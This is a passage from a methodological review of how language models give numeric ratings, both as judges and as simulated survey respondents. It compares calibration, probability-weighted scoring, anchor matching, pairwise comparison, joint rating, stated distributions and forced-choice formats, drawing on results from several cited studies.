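The fitted line stopped improving after 100 items, while score transport kept improving. The judge was 0.71 points too strict on average, and most of the benefit came from removing nearly all of that shift, which both methods did. The transport results come from a single run.

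The experiment is weaker evidence about central tendency than it appears. The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings, not people's, and the judge was a formula that distorted them. Near the middle of the scale, the formula turns a one-point difference into about 1.2 points, although Morandi describes this judge as compressing scores. The line fitted to predict the reference score from the judge's score had a slope of about 0.85, so the correction narrowed the judge's scores instead of stretching them. Morandi reads a low slope as a sign of compression, but a compressing judge with little noise would produce a slope above 1 when the line is fitted in this direction.

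Corrections for other errors can push scores away from the ends of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLM judges was stricter than human experts. The researchers fitted rising curves to 330 human scores, which raised the judges' scores and improved their agreement with one another. But no score could go above 5, so the range narrowed. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports a correction that turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on one set of summaries, and Gemini's rank agreement with people fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

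### Correcting overused numbers

Sato and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the crowding of their chat models' scores on the 0–9 scale. The simpler way was to raise the temperature, which requires collecting new replies. This spread the scores out, especially for the models whose scores were most crowded, but didn't reliably make them more accurate. Of the four temperatures tested, from 0.4 to 1.3, agreement with human scores was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models.

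The other method, distribution calibration, reweights the ten answers the model gave for each item. The weight of each answer is that score's share of all human scores divided by its share of all the model's scores. Suppose 60% of the model's scores are 8s but only 20% of people's are, so an 8 has a weight of 1/3. If 5% of the model's scores and 15% of people's are 5s, a 5 has a weight of 3. The average for an item with nine 8s and one 5 then falls from 7.7 to 6.5. An item with ten 8s stays at 8 because all its answers have the same weight.

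The table shows the results before and after this calibration. Crowding is measured by kurtosis, and correlation is with human scores.

| Model | Translation: crowding | Translation: correlation | Grammar: crowding | Grammar: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.17 → 47.93 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.03 → 2.09 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Mistral | 52.92 → 3.39 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 8.49 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
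| Llama 3 | 21.05 → 11.89 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 3.51 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2 | 4.21 → 2.70 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 2.20 → 8.16 | 0.37 → 0.35 |

Crowding fell in six of the eight cases, but the correlation with human scores rose clearly in only two. Llama 3's grammar scores became much less crowded but lost almost all of that correlation, so the added variation was not an improvement.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure a model's favourite numbers without human ratings. They ask it for random numbers on the scale and record the probability of each one. When the model later rates a text, they correct the probability of each score:

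corrected probability ∝ p(score)/p_random(score)^λ

This correction has the same form as Fujinuma's, but uses the random-number probabilities in place of a smaller model's. It lowers the probability of numbers that the model picks too often at random, and λ sets how strongly. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it can't correct a list of finished scores.

Asato and colleagues tested five small models on four tasks. The version that included the task instructions in the random-number prompt worked best overall. On sentence similarity, it raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. On summary coherence, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.38.

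The correction did little to improve ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, the task where the models' behaviour most resembled endpoint avoidance. People gave a 4 more often than any other score, but four of the five models gave a 3 to most answers. These models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a rating of 3 even more likely. The number a model picks most often when it has nothing to rate can therefore differ from the one it overuses when rating.

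The method also relies on some human ratings, because Asato and colleagues used labelled items to choose λ. When they allowed stronger corrections, with λ up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31. The strength that worked best on the labelled items was often too high for the rest.

### Using a correction on another task

A correction that improves scores on one task can make them worse on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarising, with judges that reported the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted corrections on one task, applied them to another, and counted how often the corrected scores were worse than the uncorrected ones.

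In the main test, with eight small judges, a correction with a slope and a constant made scores worse in 34% of transfers to a new task. A simpler correction that only stretched or shrank the scores made them worse in 13%, and fitting it to 16 labelled items from the new task reduced this to 9%. With four stronger judges, the slope-and-constant correction made scores worse in 55% of transfers, because these judges' uncorrected scores were better.

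Each correction from another task was based on only 24 items, so small samples may explain some of the harm. Probabilities of being correct also differ from stances on a policy. Still, a researcher who estimates k from statements about science and applies it to disputed political questions makes the same kind of transfer, with no labelled items to check the result against.

### Information missing from the rated text

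Even a perfect correction of the judge's scale can't add information the judge never had. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) studied this in *The signal is the ceiling*, using 9,961 surveys of baseball fans. Each fan rated a game from 0 to 10 and wrote about the experience, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted the rating from the text alone. Hong and colleagues work for Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the predictions.

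With the best prompt, 69% of the predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, compared with 67% for a basic prompt. The type of text made a much larger difference. Agreement was 86% for texts with only positive keywords and 44% for texts with only negative ones. Part of that gap is probably because fans who write only positive things tend to give high scores, so a prediction near 10 is unlikely to be far off.

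Some of the error was consistent enough for rescaling to help. Of the predictions that missed by two points or more, 86% were too low. With the basic prompt, fans whose predicted ratings were between 4 and 8 gave ratings that were 0.7 to 2.2 points higher on average. Raising those predictions would correct the averages. Stretching the predictions away from the midpoint of 5 would lower those below 5, which also need to go up.

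The remaining errors depend on how each fan weighed good and bad experiences. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but described a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. The fan gave the day an 8, and the model predicted a 4. Another fan complained sarcastically about long queues for food but gave the day a 10, and the model predicted a 3. A formula that turned every 3 into a 10 would correct the second prediction but make the predictions wrong for fans who did mean 3.

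Hong and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the difference between what people choose to describe and how they judge the whole day, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out other explanations, such as fans giving generous ratings. In either case, if two fans' texts lead to the same prediction, they will have the same score after any rescaling, even if one fan gave the game a 4 and the other an 8.

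## What can be asked instead of a single number?

Researchers can replace the single rating with a written answer, a comparison, or an estimate of how a whole population would answer. They can also make the model choose a side, or collect the probability it gives to every score. These methods avoid some of the problems of direct rating, but several measure something other than a position on a scale.

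### Averaging over the model's probabilities

Suppose a judge scoring a text from 1 to 5 gives a probability of 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5. At temperature zero, it answers 4. The probability-weighted score uses all three values:

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

If the probabilities for another text are 40%, 50% and 10%, the judge's rating is again 4, but the weighted score is 3.7. The weighted scores separate two texts that tie under direct rating.

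Licht and colleagues tested weighted scores on three sets of American political texts: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, campaign adverts attacking opponents, and statements in congressional hearings that ranged from fact-finding to grandstanding. Five open models scored the texts from 1 to 9. Their direct ratings bunched heavily on a few numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the adverts either a 1 or an 8. Weighting improved the results for most models, but it does little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number. Llama 3.3 70B's weighted scores for the adverts were still bunched. Without example texts in the prompt, it ranked the adverts almost as well as Qwen 2.5 72B (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with human scores), but its typical error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13 in normalised scores).

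*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. In 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods, averaging a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, picked that answer more often than taking the most probable verdict. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the larger of two test sets from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

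Most of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. In those pairs, the average favoured the better answer about 70% of the time. Widening the scale to 99 points did not improve the accuracy of the most probable score for either model. It reduced Llama's ties to 24% but increased GPT-4o's to 20%.

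Averaging works best when the model gives its score immediately. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so the average was close to the single answer. Explaining first also lowered Llama's accuracy with averaging from 79.3% to 72.7%, though GPT-4o's barely changed. This makes averaging a problem for models that always reason before answering.

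Neither study tested whether weighted scores restore missing extremes. Weighted scores are finer than single answers, but they don't necessarily spread ratings out, and they sometimes pull them toward the middle. In the first car-ban example, the model gave 55% to +1 and spread the rest over the other four values, so its answer is +1 but its weighted score is only 0.65. A model that gave 45% to +2, 50% to +1 and 5% to 0 would also answer +1, but its weighted score of 1.4 would reflect a stronger opinion. A weighted score reaches the end of the scale only if the model gives the end value all of its probability.

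The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services hide or limit. Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9 because some models write two-digit numbers as two tokens, which makes a scale from −10 to +10 harder to use. A researcher who can't see the probabilities can approximate the weighted score by asking the question many times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the replies, but this costs more.

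Refusals can also distort the result. The formula divides by the total probability of the numbers on the scale, so if a model is 95% likely to begin a refusal, its score comes from the remaining 5%. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that chat models' first-token probabilities often don't match the answers the models write. Reporting the total probability of the numbers would show when a score is based on only a small share of the model's probability.

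### Matching written answers to reference statements

A model can also answer in its own words, and a separate step can then convert the answer into a number. Maier and colleagues call their version semantic similarity rating. A model simulating a shopper writes a short reply about whether it would buy a product. An embedding model converts the reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The method then compares this list with the lists for five reference statements, or anchors, one for each score from 1 to 5.

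Suppose the reply's similarities to the five anchors are 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.78. The software subtracts the lowest similarity from each, leaving 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. It then divides each result by their total, 0.25, to get probabilities of 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%. The average score is 3.96. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be nearly equal, because embedding models produce similar embeddings for any two statements about buying a product, even opposite ones.

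Maier and colleagues compared this method with direct rating and with a two-step version, in which the model rates its own reply. The table shows how closely each matched the human answers. Similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the two distributions, and correlation is again given as a share of the highest possible value.

| Method | GPT-4o: similarity | GPT-4o: correlation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correlation |
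|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | about 80% | 0.39 | about 80% |
| Written reply, rated by the model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Written reply, matched to anchors | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | about 90% |

Part of the rise to 0.88 may come from the calculation, because the method would spread the answers over four scores even if every simulated shopper wrote the reply in the example. The two-step version gives one number per reply, so it doesn't add this spread, but it still improved GPT-4o's similarity from 0.26 to 0.72. Writing first therefore seems to help, although the rating prompt also needed examples of which score to give which statements.

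Ratings can also have a realistic distribution but rank products poorly. In the version without the shoppers' personal characteristics, Gemini's similarity was 0.91 but its correlation was only 50%. With the characteristics included, the products' average scores avoided the narrow range of direct ratings and were more spread out than even the human averages, because the models rated unattractive products lower than people did.

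The results also depend on the anchors, which Maier and colleagues adjusted by hand for these 57 surveys. They wrote new anchors for a question about the product's relevance, and matching again gave Gemini a more realistic distribution than the two-step version (0.81 against 0.62) but a lower correlation (82% against 91%). The researchers work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, so they have a commercial interest in simulated shoppers. Independent tests with anchors fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

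*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* shows how much the wording of the anchors matters. In a test of only 17 replies, replacing formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied" with descriptions of frustration or delight raised the share of exactly correct scores from 53% to 82%. On 69 human-written replies, matching was right for 90% of replies about satisfaction but only 33% of replies about importance.

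Language models were better than embeddings at scoring individual replies. On the 69 replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the expected score 87% of the time and was never off by more than one point. Embedding matching gave the expected score 65% of the time, or 77% with a different embedding model. This is consistent with the shopper results, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a distribution.

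The study was mainly concerned that a model might be biased when rating its own writing. GPT-4o's errors on texts written by Claude varied almost as little as Claude's errors did, so the narrow spread doesn't come from a model recognising its own work. GPT-4o also scored the texts too low, by 0.15 points on average compared with 0.23 for Claude, so at most a small part of that bias is specific to self-rating.

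Written answers do not always work better for political surveys. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes methods in which a simulated respondent answers freely and the same model then classifies the reply. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, reports that restricting the model to the listed answers worked best overall among the eight methods compared.

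A written answer shows the reasons and conditions behind a model's own stance on the car ban. Matching that answer to anchors is riskier, because a reply that supports the ban but discusses objections will resemble several anchors at once, and its careful style may look like a mild opinion. Human readers can tell a careful style from a mild opinion more easily, but using them costs much more.

### Comparing two items at a time

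In a pairwise comparison, the model sees two texts and chooses the one that is better, more negative or more extreme. It never has to decide what counts as a 5, so it has no end of a scale to avoid. Researchers usually convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item i has a score z and

probability that i beats j = e^(zᵢ)/(e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

If two items have scores of 1 and 0, the first should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probability. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so the scores have no natural zero or midpoint.

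Comparisons can show that a model supports a car ban more than a congestion charge, but not whether it supports either. Adding a statement with a known position would give the scores a reference point, if the model treats that statement like the others. The distances between scores can be estimated only if the model's choices are somewhat inconsistent. If one item wins every comparison, the formula that converts choices into scores can make its lead arbitrarily large, even when the real difference is small.

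The texts used by Licht and colleagues allow a direct test, because people had compared them in pairs. The table shows rank correlations with the human scores. The first two rows give the best result from any prompted model, with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative adverts | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
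| Small model trained on 2,000 human comparisons | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Comparing texts in pairs usually makes human raters more reliable, but it didn't improve the models' rankings over weighted scores. It did sometimes give more accurate distances between texts. For grandstanding, Qwen 2.5 72B's typical error was 0.19 with comparisons and 0.29 with weighted scores, even though its ranking was worse with comparisons. This error measure may favour comparisons, because the human scores and the models' comparison scores both came from the Bradley–Terry model.

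The model in the last row, DeBERTa-v3-large, is far smaller than the prompted ones. Licht and colleagues trained it on pairs of texts to give a higher score to the one people had chosen. After training, it scores each text separately, without further comparisons. On grandstanding, training on only 500 human comparisons was enough to match the best prompted model's ranking. This is a good option for measuring texts, but it can't be used to measure a chat model's opinions because it replaces the chat model.

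Whether comparisons help also depends on the judge. In the tests by Wang and colleagues where the judges did not reason before answering, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when it compared the two directly, against 88.0% with separate weighted scores. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with direct comparison, at 68.6% against 79.3%.

The main drawback of comparing texts in pairs is the number of prompts. Rating 100 texts directly takes 100 prompts. Comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if each pair is shown in both orders to cancel out a bias toward one position. Comparing each text with only 20 others reduces the total to 2,000, including both orders.

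### Rating several cases in one prompt

Joint rating keeps the numbered scale but gives the model several cases at once. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate their job applications one at a time and in random groups of three and five, then compared each rating with the application's intended quality.

On the scale with verbal labels, the average error was about 0.75 points when applications were rated one at a time and 0.51 when they were rated in groups of five. Groups of three reduced the error only to 0.67. Rating applications together also increased the spread of the scores and reduced leniency. When the scale defined each score as a fifth of all applications, rating in groups of five brought each score's share close to the correct 20%.

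The chief-executive ratings also became more spread out, but they probably did not become more accurate overall. On the scale of fifths, the average was already too high at 3.57 when executives were rated singly, and it rose to about 3.68 when they were rated in groups of five. The share of executives with the lowest score rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Joint rating therefore made the executives' ratings more lenient on this scale, although Rilke and Sliwka argue that it corrects whichever bias is stronger in the single ratings, which is central tendency for the executives and leniency for the applications.

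Another weakness of joint rating is that a score can depend on which other cases are in the prompt. An average application may look excellent beside four poor ones. Assigning cases to groups at random reduces this problem across a large sample, and rating each case in several groups would show how much its score varies. A researcher could have a model rate policy statements the same way, but a +2 might then mean only that the model supports that policy more than the others on the list.

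### Asking how a population would answer

Researchers who want to simulate public opinion can ask a model for the whole distribution of answers in one reply, such as the percentage of Americans who would choose each option. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading its probabilities for the answer options, having it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asking it to state the percentages.

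The researchers first told the models the probability that a biased coin would land heads. The models' token probabilities were often far from that figure, but their sequences and stated percentages were much closer. The researchers then asked about the opinions and reading preferences of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 for stated percentages, 0.278 for sequences and 0.550 for token probabilities. Assuming that every answer was equally common gave an error of 0.363, which was lower than the error for token probabilities.

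Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar advantage in asking for a distribution instead of simulating individuals. They asked GPT-4o mini 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study for 20 groups defined by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, stated the group's distribution of answers once. The stated distribution was closer to the real one in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases and needed a twentieth as many prompts.

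The simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times. On average, the standard deviation of their answers was 0.423 lower than that of people's answers, while that of the stated distributions was 0.042 higher. Stated distributions can be slightly too wide, and they did worse in some cases where nearly everyone in a group agreed. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of stated distributions, because the simulated individuals had to justify each answer before giving it, and reasoning first narrowed the judges' probabilities in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison covers only one model and one country's survey.

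*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports an extreme case of repetition. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked 300 times to choose a destination for travellers from one airport, it named only two places. When it was asked once for a distribution, it included 35. Greater variety doesn't make the percentages accurate, so they still need to be checked against real choices.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared survey answers from four models, using both single-answer and distribution prompts, with a simple table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest of the paper's simple baselines, and on questions about values around the world, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The models also exaggerated the differences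 between groups two- to fourfold. Stretching simulated answers to correct their narrow spread could make those differences larger.

A stated distribution works well for simulating a population, because the researcher wants to know how many people hold each view. It doesn't measure the model's own stance, since a model might estimate that 30% of Americans strongly support car bans whether or not it favours them.

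### Removing the middle or forcing a choice

A scale without a midpoint makes the model pick a side, but a model that avoids −2 and +2 can still answer every question with −1 or +1. A model with no opinion must also pick a side, so the scale needs a separate option for refusing. A yes-or-no question has no end points to avoid, but it doesn't measure whether support is mild or strong.

Forcing a yes-or-no choice can also shift the answers. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models simulate survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values, either by rating their support from 0 to 10 or by answering yes or no. If ratings above 5 count as support and the 5s are split at random, the models supported 74.5% of the statements on the scale but 60.7% with yes or no.

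A preference for the word "no" could explain part of this, so Lu and colleagues replaced the words with numbers. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, both lower than support on the scale. The statements have no correct answers, so the scale may have made the models too agreeable, or the forced choice may have made them too negative.

In a second task, the models judged 213 news headlines that people had also rated, which helps to separate these explanations. The models classed 39.9% of the headlines as positive on a scale from 1 to 6, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between two neutral letters. Compared with the human ratings, the forced choices were too negative, while the scale ratings showed no consistent bias. When "no" meant positive, the share classed as positive rose to 59.3%, so the wording of the options can matter more than the format.

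People may be biased in the opposite direction from models. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to answer yes to a binary question than on a continuous scale. A forced choice may therefore make models and people answer differently even when their opinions are the same.

A series of yes-or-no questions can recover some of the lost detail. A researcher could ask separately whether cities should close their centres to cars on Sundays, whether they should do so every day, and whether they should also close all residential areas. The strongest measure a model accepts gives a rough idea of its position. The answers don't show how firmly the model supports that measure, and each question needs a reversed version to detect a tendency to answer yes or no regardless of what is asked.

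### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank texts by quality or intensity | Weighted scores, or comparisons if the probabilities are hidden | No independent check of absolute level |
| Rate cases against a stated standard | Joint rating, with data on comparable cases | Scores may depend on the group |
| Simulate customers' ratings and reasons | Written replies matched to anchors | Anchors need testing for each question |
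| Estimate the spread of public opinion | Stated distribution | Needs survey data as a check |
| Find which side a model takes | Forced choice in both wordings | Loses strength and may shift answers |
| Judge how strongly a model argues | Written arguments read by people | Slow, and style can affect the judgment |

A study of a model's own opinions will usually need at least two of these methods, because a forced choice shows the direction of an opinion and written arguments give some evidence of its strength. If the model chooses the same side under both wordings and argues for it without reservation, a direct rating of +1 probably understates its expressed stance. If its arguments are balanced or change sides between attempts, the +1 may be accurate, and rescaling it to a more extreme value would exaggerate the model's opinion.
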